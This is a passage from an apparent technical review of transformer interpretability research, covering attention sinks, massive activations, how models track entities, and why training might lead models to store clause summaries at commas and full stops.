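Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found an exception to the pattern these cases might suggest, that models wait until the end of a phrase and then rely on a summary there. In their task, a prompt describes what is in seven boxes and then lists changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model then has to complete "Box 2 contains the". Most of the results below are for CodeLlama-13B.

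The model seems to collect the relevant information only once the question is clear, rather than updating a list of all the boxes as it processes the text. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the final "the" to identify which box each object was in. For objects that the text had mentioned, accuracy stayed below 30 per cent, where chance is about 12. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90 per cent, where chance is 50. The updated contents of a box also couldn't be decoded from the phrase that described the change.

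The model does mark removed objects earlier. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe can read that the jar has been removed from the vector at "jar" and, even more accurately, from the one at the box number. To test whether the model relies on the directions the probe used, Tang and colleagues erased them in one layer at a time. If it does, it should name the jar again while still listing the box's other contents. This happened when they erased the directions at "jar" in early layers. Erasing them at the box number had no effect on whether the model named the removed object, even though that position has access to the whole instruction and so seems a better place for a summary.

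A failed erasure in a single layer isn't conclusive, because later layers may restore the signal. But Tang and colleagues also tried reversing the signal at the box number, without success. Their explanation is that the model marks only the object as removed. If so, it should ignore which box the instruction names. To test this, they put a hat in Box 3, told the model to remove the hat from Box 0, and asked what was in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left out the hat in 84 per cent of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark at "hat" brought the hat back into the answer in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 per cent of Llama's.

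The same model does use the box number when an instruction puts something into a box. Erasing the signal at the box number makes the model omit the new object, while erasing it at the object word has a smaller effect. So the position that matters can depend on the verb, even when the phrases are otherwise almost the same.

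## Attention sinks and whether they hold information

The first token of a text can receive a large share of the attention even though the causal mask keeps later words out of its vector. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged attention over all layers and heads. The first position received about 40 per cent in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, 49 per cent in Qwen-3-14B, and 65 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each input began with a special beginning-of-sequence token, so the vector at that position held no information about any word in the text.

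Punctuation is harder to judge. A full stop comes after the clause it ends, so it can hold information about the whole clause, and some models do seem to store that information there. But full stops can also be attention sinks, and in some models the process that turns a token into a sink makes it a poor place to store information about a clause.

### From BERT's separator to the first token

Researchers first studied this kind of attention in BERT, whose input has a separator token at the end of each sentence. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in several middle layers went to separators. In one head, direct objects usually attended to their verbs, while other words mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when there is nothing relevant to attend to. *Attention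 Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, shows that heads in deeper layers often attend to full stops instead.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the size of the vector each token contributes after scaling by its attention weight. In BERT, separator tokens, full stops and commas had very small value vectors, which largely cancelled their high attention weights. These tokens therefore contributed much less to the heads' output than their weights alone would suggest.

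Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted a model to process endless text while storing keys and values only for recent tokens. The model's predictions became far worse once the first few tokens were no longer stored, even when those tokens were irrelevant to the current text. Keeping the first four fixed the problem. Replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but not those particular ones.

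### What a head gains from a sink

An attention head can't switch off, because its attention weights have to add up to one. Su and colleagues describe a common explanation for sinks: when no token is relevant, the head still has to put its attention somewhere, and a token with a small value vector adds the least to the head's output.

According to the no-operation account, an attention sink lets a head add very little to the residual stream when the text doesn't contain what the head detects. Suppose a head detects negative words and the text has none. If it spreads its attention over ordinary tokens whose value vectors have a length of 10 and point the same way, it adds a vector of length 10 to the residual stream. If it instead puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink at the first token, whose value vector has a length of 0.1, the sink adds only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the other tokens together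 add at most 0.1 × 10 = 1. The head's output shrinks by about nine tenths, and almost all of what remains comes from the other tokens. With 0.99 of the attention on the sink, the output would have a length of about 0.2.

The sink's value vector doesn't have to be close to zero, though. If it is the same in every text, the head adds the same vector each time, which works like a constant bias in the head's output. The sink then affects the output without holding any information about the current text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed an account of this kind. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarises evidence that massive activations don't form in models that have explicit bias parameters for this purpose.

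Neither account fully explains why a model would benefit from doing so little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks limit over-mixing. Each layer of attention blends vectors from several positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar for the model to tell tokens apart. Suppose each step of attention passes on half of any change. A change of 1 at "hates" becomes 0.5 at a second token and 0.25 at a third. If a sink takes 90 per cent of the attention at each step, these numbers fall to 0.05 and 0.0025. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change affected other positions more if they left out the beginning-of-sequence token.

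They therefore also expect stronger sinks in models trained on longer contexts, where there is more to mix. Sun and colleagues' results only partly fit this. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and measured the proportion of heads with a sink. The proportion rose from 42.1 to 46.3 per cent when they raised the maximum context from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but a further increase to 4,096 made no real difference. It fell to 13 per cent when they trained a model to predict only tokens at positions 1,024 to 4,096, and to 1.2 per cent with only positions 2,048 to 4,096.

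Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help some heads concentrate on nearby tokens by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. That could still limit mixing, so the two explanations are compatible. But if long contexts were the main reason for sinks, training only on long contexts should leave most of them in place.

### How a spike forms

Sinks often occur at tokens with massive activations, which Sun and colleagues call spikes. They traced how spikes form in several Llama and Qwen models, in most detail for Llama 2 7B.

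The spike comes from an early feed-forward block. In Llama, these blocks compute two linear projections of the normalised vector, pass one through a function called SiLU, and multiply the two together entry by entry. For a spiking token, SiLU changes its input very little, so the block is in effect multiplying two linear functions of the same vector. In the few channels that spike, one direction $s$ dominates the result:

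$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised vector and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant for channel $k$. Llama 2 7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, and normalisation gives them a length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ (ignoring a learned scaling factor). The square is 4,096 for a vector that points exactly along $s$ and averages 1 for a vector in a random direction. The block therefore produces a very large output for a well-aligned token and very little for most others. All the spiking channels share nearly the same direction $s$, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

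The details may differ between models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the assumption about SiLU holds for only a few models, and proposes a single gating channel as the trigger.

Almost any token will spike if it comes first. Sun and colleagues tested every item in the vocabularies of seven models, and at least 98 per cent of them spiked in first position. This makes sense because the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. Training can shape this transformation so that its output points along $s$. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose starting vectors had barely changed during training.

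The spike stays in the residual stream through the middle blocks, because the values they add to the same channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size but with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the spike appears in the feed-forward block of the second layer and disappears in the feed-forward block of the 31st.

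### What normalisation does to the context

Before each attention or feed-forward block, Llama normalises a copy of the vector:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. A spike greatly increases the vector's length, so dividing by that length shrinks everything else.

Suppose a full stop holds "John dislikes parties" in a context component of length 50, and its other content has length 100 and lies in a separate direction. The table shows what the next block receives with and without a spike of 1,000.

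| | Without a spike | With a spike of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spike after normalisation | 0 | 63.6 |
| Other content after normalisation | 57.2 | 6.4 |
| Context after normalisation | 28.6 | 3.2 |

The spike makes the normalised context component nine times smaller. If John loved parties instead and the component were −50, the two normalised vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.60 without the spike and 0.995 with it. With the spike, a block would therefore receive almost the same input whether John loved or hated parties. The largest activation in Sun and colleagues' baseline model was 3,818, and a spike of that size would reduce the normalised context component to about 0.8.

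In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different spiking tokens had similarities close to 1.0 after the early feed-forward block. Because these vectors are so alike once normalised, they produce similar keys. In some heads, the queries from ordinary tokens are closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens, so the spiking token becomes a sink. In other heads, the queries are closer to the keys of ordinary tokens, so those heads may give the spiking token no special attention.

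A token in this state is a poor summary for the model's own later layers. Its information about John barely changes its key, so later layers can't easily select it for that information. Its queries are also nearly constant, so it can't easily adjust which earlier tokens it gathers information from.

However, the context component in the residual stream is still 50. A decoder that works on the raw vector, or rescales each entry separately as McCoy and colleagues did for full stops, might recover it easily.

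A large enough attention weight can also make up for the shrinkage. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the spiking full stop takes 0.9 × 3.2, or about 2.9, of the context component, as much as it would take from an ordinary token with a weight of 0.1. Sinks can therefore still contribute context, though inefficiently, and a head that uses them to do nothing would normally have a value matrix that suppresses the sinks' contents.

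The context becomes easier to use again after the spike disappears, but few or no attention blocks remain to use it. In Llama 2 7B, only the last attention block comes after the spike is removed. In Llama 3 8B, the final feed-forward block removes the spike, so no attention head receives the vector afterward. Heads before the spike forms can still use the token normally, but they are only in the first two layers of these two models. In Qwen3 8B, the spike forms later, so heads in the first seven layers can do so.

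### Sinks without spikes

An attention sink can form without a spike. Sun and colleagues changed one part of their 7-billion-parameter model at a time, retraining it from scratch after each change. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
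| Entry-by-entry squashing instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |

An extra normalisation step limits what each block can add, so huge spikes are harder to build up. It cuts the largest activation by 86 per cent but hardly changes the share of heads with a sink. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately produces the smallest spikes and the most sinks. Removing weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, has the opposite effect. In small pilot models, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate on the attention output cut the largest activation by 52 per cent but attention to the sink by only 17 per cent, and the 17 per cent drop is within the variation between training runs.

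The sink and the spike can also appear at different layers. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, counted a sink as formed once at least half the heads in a layer gave the first position more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. In Qwen3, this happened at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for another forty, but the spike appeared at layer 6 for both groups. So in the first group, the sink formed before the spike that is supposed to explain it. The spike may still help maintain the sink in later layers.

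In GPT-2, massive activations are part of a different circuit. Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector, and it adds a constant (a query bias) to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that the first feed-forward network turns the first position's vector into a few extreme values. These produce a key that matches the query bias in most of the deeper heads. Since every query includes the bias, every later token tends to attend to the first position.

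They tested each part of this circuit in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on prose, mathematics and code. The table gives the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
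| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that use the extreme values | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

The position vector is essential to the sink, but the word in first position makes almost no difference. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models have sinks without a query bias or learned position vectors, so different architectures must produce them in different ways.

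A full stop in the middle of a text doesn't have the first position's vector, so this circuit shouldn't turn it into a sink. GPT-2's full stops may therefore be able to hold the facts that Chauhan and colleagues looked for, though neither study tested this.

### Do full stops become sinks?

Sun and colleagues argue that full stops and line breaks can become spikes in much the same way as the first token. A delimiter's starting vector lines up closely with the learned scaling factors that Llama applies after normalisation, which makes the scaled vector unusually large. In many early heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it. Because it takes in little from other tokens, it undergoes nearly the same fixed transformation as a first token, and its vector ends up pointing in the same direction $s$. The main text gives counts for first tokens but no similar counts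 for delimiters, so it's hard to tell how many full stops this applies to.

If this is right, a spiking full stop is a poor summary because it gathers little context before the spike, and later layers have difficulty using that context.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) measured the largest activation at each of the eight tokens in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in models with several mixtures of ordinary attention and linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. The massive activations were concentrated at the first token, "Summer", and the first full stop. The study doesn't identify the second full stop as a site of massive activations, even though it is the same token and also ends a sentence. This suggests that being a full stop isn't enough to cause a spike, and that an earlier full stop may make a later one less likely to spike.

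Adler and colleagues have evidence that seems to point the other way. They tried to predict how the average vector for each token changes from layer to layer, and their method failed badly in Llama-3.2-3B. The largest errors were mostly at line breaks, punctuation and other tokens at clause boundaries, so they checked whether these tokens were spikes. The median size of the boundary tokens' values in the massive-activation channels was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content tokens. They also found no sign that the boundary tokens split into two groups, one with high values and one with low.

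This is good evidence that a typical full stop in Llama-3.2-3B doesn't have a spike. It doesn't contradict what Sun and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B, because the two papers studied different models and measured different things. A median is almost unaffected by a few extreme values, so it would hardly change if only the first of 25 full stops in a passage had a spike. The check for two groups makes it unlikely that a large minority of full stops have spikes, but it could miss a group as small as one in 25.

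The beginning-of-sequence token may also matter. Adler and colleagues put one at the start of every input, so a sink was always available there. In the example about summer and winter, the first position held an ordinary word. Researchers could test the token's effect by running the same passages with and without it and counting the full stops that spike in each case.

Whether boundary tokens count as sinks also depends on the definition. In Llama-3.2-3B, they received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. Adler and colleagues call them local sinks, but add that the attention comes from different queries than the attention to the first token. A full stop with 1.5 times an ordinary token's share falls far short of Yang and Song's threshold of 30 per cent of attention in half the heads, which they apply only to the first position.

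Su and colleagues give a different rule, under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ij} > \tau \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ik}$$

The attention each position gives out sums to one, so the average on the right is always one. With $\tau = 1000$, Su and colleagues' example value, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could count as a sink. The rule also favours early tokens under a causal mask, because more positions can attend to them. A full stop near the end of a long text might receive half the attention of every later token and still fail the test.

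So the two papers may not disagree. Some models could have activation spikes at one or two early full stops and ordinary activations at the rest. Others might have spikes only at the first token, with slightly more attention than usual at clause boundaries. Neither paper shows which pattern most current models have.

One could test the effect on summaries directly by sorting the full stops in a single model by their largest activation, then patching those with and without a spike. If the spike account is right, replacing the context part should have little effect on the model's answer at a spiking full stop but could have a large effect at an ordinary one. A decoder might still recover the clause from both kinds of full stop.

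### Sinks that mark the tokens after them

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) suggest in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that sinks later in a text have a different purpose from the one at the start. If a head only needs somewhere to put unused attention, a single sink at the first token should be enough. In their proposed mechanism, "catch, tag, and release", a sink attracts attention from the tokens after it and adds the same marker to all of them. Later layers can then use the marker to identify which part of the text a token belongs to.

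The paper's theoretical example is a two-layer attention model that has to average the numbers after a separator. Given 7, 1, separator, 2, 4, the answer is 3. In the first layer, 2 and 4 attend almost entirely to the separator, which adds a large number, the tag, to a reserved part of their vectors. The 7 and 1 come before the separator, so the causal mask keeps them from attending to it and they get no tag. In the second layer, the last token divides its attention equally between the tagged numbers, which gives (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.

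The separator holds no number and no summary of the numbers before it. It supplies only the information that a token comes after the separator. A sink like this can be very useful to the model even though a decoder would recover nothing about the earlier text from it. The theorem shows that this solution works as the tag becomes very large. It doesn't rule out other solutions, although the abstract says that tasks such as averaging "necessitate" the mechanism.

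Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in a trained language model, Phi-3 Medium. In their main example, one head in layer 3 has two sinks. When they reduced the head's outputs to their main directions of variation, the tokens fell into groups according to the sink they had attended to. The inputs to the feed-forward network in layer 17 showed a similar grouping. Tagging would produce these groups, but the tokens after a second sink also come later in the text and may have a different subject, so they could form similar groups in deeper layers even without a tag. A stronger test would be to remove the tag from one group of tokens and check whether later heads fail to distinguish the two parts of the text.

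Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of removing half the weights from Phi-3 Medium. One of them, OATS, keeps a simplified component of the weight matrices that the researchers link to sinks, while the other two can lose some of the sinks. On MMLU, all three versions performed similarly with no worked examples in the prompt, but OATS pulled further ahead as examples were added. This fits the idea that the model needs tags to separate the examples. However, OATS may preserve other things that help with worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sinks.

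They say their proposal doesn't contradict the no-operation and bias accounts, which they think describe the first token correctly. The proposal is harder to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that spiking tokens become almost identical after normalisation. If two sinks have nearly the same normalised vector, a head copies nearly the same value from each. Tokens that attend to the first sink would then get the same tag as tokens that attend to the second, and later layers couldn't use the tag to tell the two groups apart.

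The tagging head in Phi-3 might avoid this problem by acting before the spike forms. Alternatively, the value matrix might amplify small differences that remain after normalisation, or the two sinks might have different patterns of extreme values, unlike in Llama 2. Comparing the tagging head's value vectors at the two sinks would help to decide between these explanations.

### Putting a summary in the first token

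*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision-language models (models that take both images and text), seems at first to show that the first token can hold a summary. Zhu and colleagues report that they could use the vector at a model's beginning-of-sequence token to identify which of 500 inputs the model had received. Accuracy peaked at about 68 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing.

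This result required a change to the causal mask. In one layer, the beginning-of-sequence token could attend to the whole prompt, including the image, while every other token kept the usual mask. Without this change, the token's vector was nearly the same for every input, as expected. The experiment shows that these models can use the first position to carry a summary placed there, but it is not evidence that the first token of an ordinary causal model holds any information about the prompt.

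The change also improved performance without retraining. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B reached 46.3 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for the best other method tested. The gains were less consistent elsewhere, and on QuAC, which asks questions in a conversation, the ordinary prompt gave the best word-overlap score. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data, which they excluded from the final evaluation.

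Giving the first token some content also made it less of a sink. Its share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the attention moved mainly to the question and instructions. This fits the idea that a constant vector makes a good sink, because the new vector varies with the prompt and no longer gives later heads the same key. The improvement could therefore come from the summary or from the extra attention to the prompt. The extra attention is unlikely to explain all of it, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average score rose by 3.6 points over the best alternative although attention to the first token fell by only 2 points. Qwen3-VL-8B gained just 1.4 points despite its much larger shift in attention.

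## Why training would favour summaries at low-content tokens

Patching shows that Pythia-2.8b uses sentiment stored at commas, but not why the model learned to store it there. Training rewards good predictions of the next token at every position in every training text, and doesn't directly reward summarising clauses. This could still lead a model to store information about the preceding clause at commas and full stops, for several possible reasons. Most of them could be true together, but they make different predictions.

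### The first position with the whole clause

The simplest argument is that, because of the causal mask, the comma is the first position where the model has access to both the whole clause and evidence that the clause has probably ended.

This explains why a summary wouldn't form before the comma, but not why it wouldn't form one token later. If 100 predictions remain from the comma onwards, a summary at the comma can help with all 100, while a summary at "and" can help with 99. The advantage seems too small to matter by itself.

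The theorem by Prottasha and colleagues, that information never decreases from one position to the next, would be a stronger argument, but the full proof adds an assumption that the sketch leaves out. Let $H_t$ be the information in the first $t$ tokens and $I_t$ the part of it that the vector at position $t$ holds, so that $H_t - I_t$ is what the vector has lost. They assume that this loss never grows by more than the information the new token brings:

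$$(H_{t+1} - I_{t+1}) - (H_t - I_t) \le H_{t+1} - H_t$$

Cancelling the $H$ terms leaves $I_{t+1} \ge I_t$, which is the conclusion, so the proof is circular. Even if the claim were true, it would favour the last token of a text over a comma in the middle.

Their own probes give it limited support. In one late layer, a probe on the first token classified texts with 47 to 57 per cent accuracy, while a probe on a token near the end reached 82 to 90 per cent. But pooling all the tokens raised accuracy by another one to three points, and they chose each position by its distance from the end of the text, not by whether the token was a delimiter.

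### How later losses train earlier positions

Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token from there. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the total loss $L$. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) separate the sources of this adjustment by treating each position as if it had its own copy of the parameters, $\theta_j$. The gradient is then

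$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_j \Big( \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_j} \ell_j}_{\text{local}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i>j} \nabla_{\theta_j} \ell_i}_{\text{later positions}} \Big)$$

At the comma after "John hates parties", the local term favours any information that helps predict the next word, "and". The sum over later positions favours storing any information at the comma that helps predict "avoids", "possible" and the rest of the text.

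The later losses reach the comma through its keys and values. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the equations for an attention head give this gradient for the value vector at position $j$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\, W_O^\top$$

Each position contributes in proportion to the attention it gives to $j$. Suppose ten later positions each give the comma a weight of 0.3 and the word "and" a weight of 0.1. If the same change to the value vectors would reduce all their errors, the comma's value vector gets three times as much training signal from them as the value vector at "and". The comma then becomes more useful, and heads may learn to attend to it more, so a slight preference for commas early in training could grow. This is a plausible consequence of the equation, but confirming it would require measurements during training.

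The gradient argument explains how any position could come to store information for later use, but one of the other arguments is needed to explain why this would happen at delimiters in particular.

### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

Later positions might also benefit from information that the model computed for the comma's own prediction. Wu and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In *pre-caching*, a model computes something that doesn't help its present prediction but will help later ones. With *breadcrumbs*, the features that help the present prediction are also the ones that later positions need. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models by blocking the gradient from later losses to earlier positions. Later positions in a myopic model can still attend to the comma, but training doesn't adjust what the model computes there to help predict later words.

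The first experiment used a synthetic task. Each position receives a random number $x$, and the correct output is usually just that number, but with probability $p$ it is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. An efficient two-layer solution computes each sine at its own position in the first layer and adds them up in the second. The ordinarily trained model had features consistent with this solution even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90 per cent of the sines are never needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). The ordinary model's scaled loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. So a small transformer can learn to pre-cache a result that it will rarely use.

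The results for ordinary text were quite different. They trained versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, with earlier vectors supplied by the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic model gets 94 per cent of the benefit without learning to store anything for later. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small models.

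This doesn't rule out pre-caching at commas. A difference of 0.12 averaged over all tokens could come from a slight benefit everywhere or a large one for the few words that depend on a fact like John's preference. Sequences of 64 tokens are also too short for a summary to be of much use. On longer texts, the myopic GPT-2 did better than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence but fell behind as the context grew.

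Wu and colleagues also found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The largest of these is the model that uses commas in the stories about John and Mary. However, all the Pythia models started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training. Myopic training may have had to undo pre-caching and find a substitute for it, so part of the gap could reflect how much each model had to relearn.

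Wu and colleagues tested low-content tokens more directly in another experiment. They trained GPT-2 to multiply numbers written with the last digit first and padded with zeros, so that 73 became "3 7 0 0". The padding comes after the significant digits, much as a comma comes after a clause. Padding numbers of up to five digits to ten places instead of five improved the ordinary model's accuracy. With myopic training, accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues infer that ordinary training teaches the model to do useful computation at the zeros, although predicting another zero requires almost none.

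*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), a later study of planning, also found that the task matters. It measured how much information a model's computation before its output contains about later tokens. In one synthetic task, this information was mostly about the next few tokens, but in another, the amount remained high for tokens much further ahead.

### Side effects of shared weights

A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so it may compute a feature at a comma only because that feature is useful at other positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. For example, text that ends in "Review Sentiment:" trains the weights to compute sentiment at the colon. The same weights might then compute sentiment at commas too, and attention heads in later layers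 could learn to use the result.

Rofin and colleagues split the gradient for a feature at one position into a direct part from that position's own prediction, a pre-cached part from later predictions that use the feature, and a shared part that doesn't pass through the feature. They applied this to a model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game, and estimated how much each part had contributed to the model's representation of the board. Some squares had no effect on which moves were legal next, so the model didn't need them for its immediate prediction. For these squares, the 95 per cent interval for the shared contribution was 2.9 to 9.9 on their scale, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for the pre-cached contribution and −4.7 to 2.7 for the direct one.

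Circuit sharing therefore seems to be the largest source of these features, although Othello is very different from English. Myopic training blocks pre-caching but leaves the weights shared, so a myopic model could still compute a feature at a comma that doesn't help predict the next word. The small gap in the GPT-2 results therefore doesn't show that every useful feature at a comma was computed to predict the next word.

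### When the next word needs the gist

In some cases, though, predicting the next word may be reason enough to store a summary at a low-content token. After "John hates parties.", a good model gives "He" a high probability, which requires knowing who the sentence was about. After "a funny," in a film review, the next adjective is likely to be positive too. The loss on that next word would then train the model to represent sentiment at the comma, even if no later position used it.

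This fits the film reviews, where removing sentiment at the commas made Pythia less accurate. It fits the mood stories less well, because the model can predict "and" after "John hates parties," without keeping track of whether John or Mary hates them. It is also hard to apply to the rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned at a line break, because choosing the first word of the new line may not have required a plan.

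The clearest prediction is that a model should not learn to summarise earlier text at a token whose successor never varies. In prompts that pair "Q:" with "A:", the token after "A" is always a colon, so representing the task at "A" would not reduce the local loss. Consistent with this, Li, Campbell and colleagues found that task vectors transferred reliably only from the colon after "A". Their probe could still identify the task at "A", which suggests that predicting the next token doesn't fully explain where the model represents the task. However, attention could have carried traces of the task to "A" even if they had no use there.

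### Spare room at a comma

A model has to keep the meaning of a word like "hates" available to later positions. A comma has little meaning to preserve, so its position may have more room for information about other tokens.

Any extra room for a summary at a comma can't come mainly from the comma taking fewer bits to identify. If one token in twenty is a comma, identifying it takes about 4.3 bits, while a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens takes about 16.6. A difference of 12 bits is small for a vector with thousands of entries. A content word also brings many associations, like "Marvel" and "armor" at the end of "Iron Man", and these may interfere with other information more than the word's identity does. But the model also has to predict what follows the comma, which may need as much of the vector as any prediction at a noun. A massive activation would also reduce the usable room at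 a delimiter.

The argument depends on some competition for space. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether storing information for later interferes with predicting the next token. They added an extra position after every token and made the prediction there, leaving the original position to hold information for later. The model kept the extra position's keys and values in memory for only 64 tokens. As a control, they trained a model that had the same extra step but used one position for both jobs.

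| Validation loss | 131 million parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.858 | 2.458 |
| Extra step, one position does both jobs | 2.829 | 2.410 |
| Extra step, separate positions | 2.810 | 2.390 |

More than half of the improvement comes from the extra step. Separating the jobs lowers the loss by a further 0.019 in the smaller model and 0.020 in the larger one. Most of the results come from single training runs, but Monea and colleagues repeated a shorter run of the 131-million-parameter model with three seeds and found a significant difference. The new model's loss was also 0.02 lower in the GPT-2 experiment when the ordinary model supplied the earlier vectors, so the new model no longer had to store anything for later.

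So there seems to be some competition, though not much. Both figures are averages over all tokens and don't measure whether commas have more room than nouns. The model with supplied vectors would be a good way to test this, because any improvement at a comma must come from what the model does at the comma itself. If commas have spare room, freeing them from storage should barely improve next-word prediction, while freeing nouns should improve it more.

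### Combining before retrieval

A model may also combine the words of a clause early because later positions need the combination rather than the separate words. For example, to complete "John loves parties, Mary hates parties. John feels very", a later head needs information about who feels what, which the word "hates" alone doesn't provide.

Suppose that "loves" has a sentiment of +2 and "hates" has −2, and that a head at "very" attends equally to both because both express a feeling. Its output is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Now suppose that earlier layers have stored "John, positive" at the comma and "Mary, negative" at the full stop. A head that attends to information about John might give the comma a score of 3 and the full stop a score of 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.95 and 0.05, so the head's output is roughly +1.8.

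Without the stored combinations, the model has to find John's clause, find the verb in it and connect the two at the last position. Each step that depends on an earlier one needs a later layer. If the model combines them at the comma, it needs only one retrieval step at the end, and every position after the comma can reuse the result.

The model doesn't always need a comma to combine words. "Loves" comes after "John", so its vector can already hold the pair after one layer. But in "John loves nothing about parties", the vector at "loves" can't represent how John feels, because "nothing about parties" comes later. The full clause is available only at its end, so the argument about the first complete position applies again there.

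The synthetic experiments support the general idea. In the sine task, a myopic model has to process ten numbers at once when it needs them, and does badly. Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer models to find which tokens most often follow the letter "A". The efficient solution marks each token that follows an "A" and then collects the marked tokens. The models couldn't learn this with myopic training, because the marks don't help with any immediate prediction.

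Language models don't always combine facts early, however. In the task with seven boxes, CodeLlama seemed to combine them only after the question identified a box. Tracking the contents of every box would take a lot of space, and most of the work would be wasted. Combining facts early is most useful when the text makes it fairly clear which combination the model will need. The sine task shows that this clarity isn't strictly necessary, at least in a small model with spare capacity.

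### What a summary can lose

A single vector can hold only limited information. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues found that a decoder could recover every simple sentence from the vector at its full stop, but made mistakes on complex ones. Later positions might lose the same details if they depended on that vector alone.

Research on graph neural networks, which pass information between connected nodes, calls this problem over-squashing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) applies the idea to language models, treating each token as a node that can send information to itself and to every later token. The last token receives information from all the earlier ones and has to fit it into one vector. Early tokens also have a longer "runway", meaning more routes by which their information can reach the end.

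We can count the routes through three layers of attention from each token to the final full stop in "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible." At each layer, information can stay where it is or move to any later position.

| Starting token | Routes to the full stop |
|---|---|
| "John" | 55 |
| "hates" | 45 |
| comma | 28 |
| "possible" | 3 |
| full stop | 1 |

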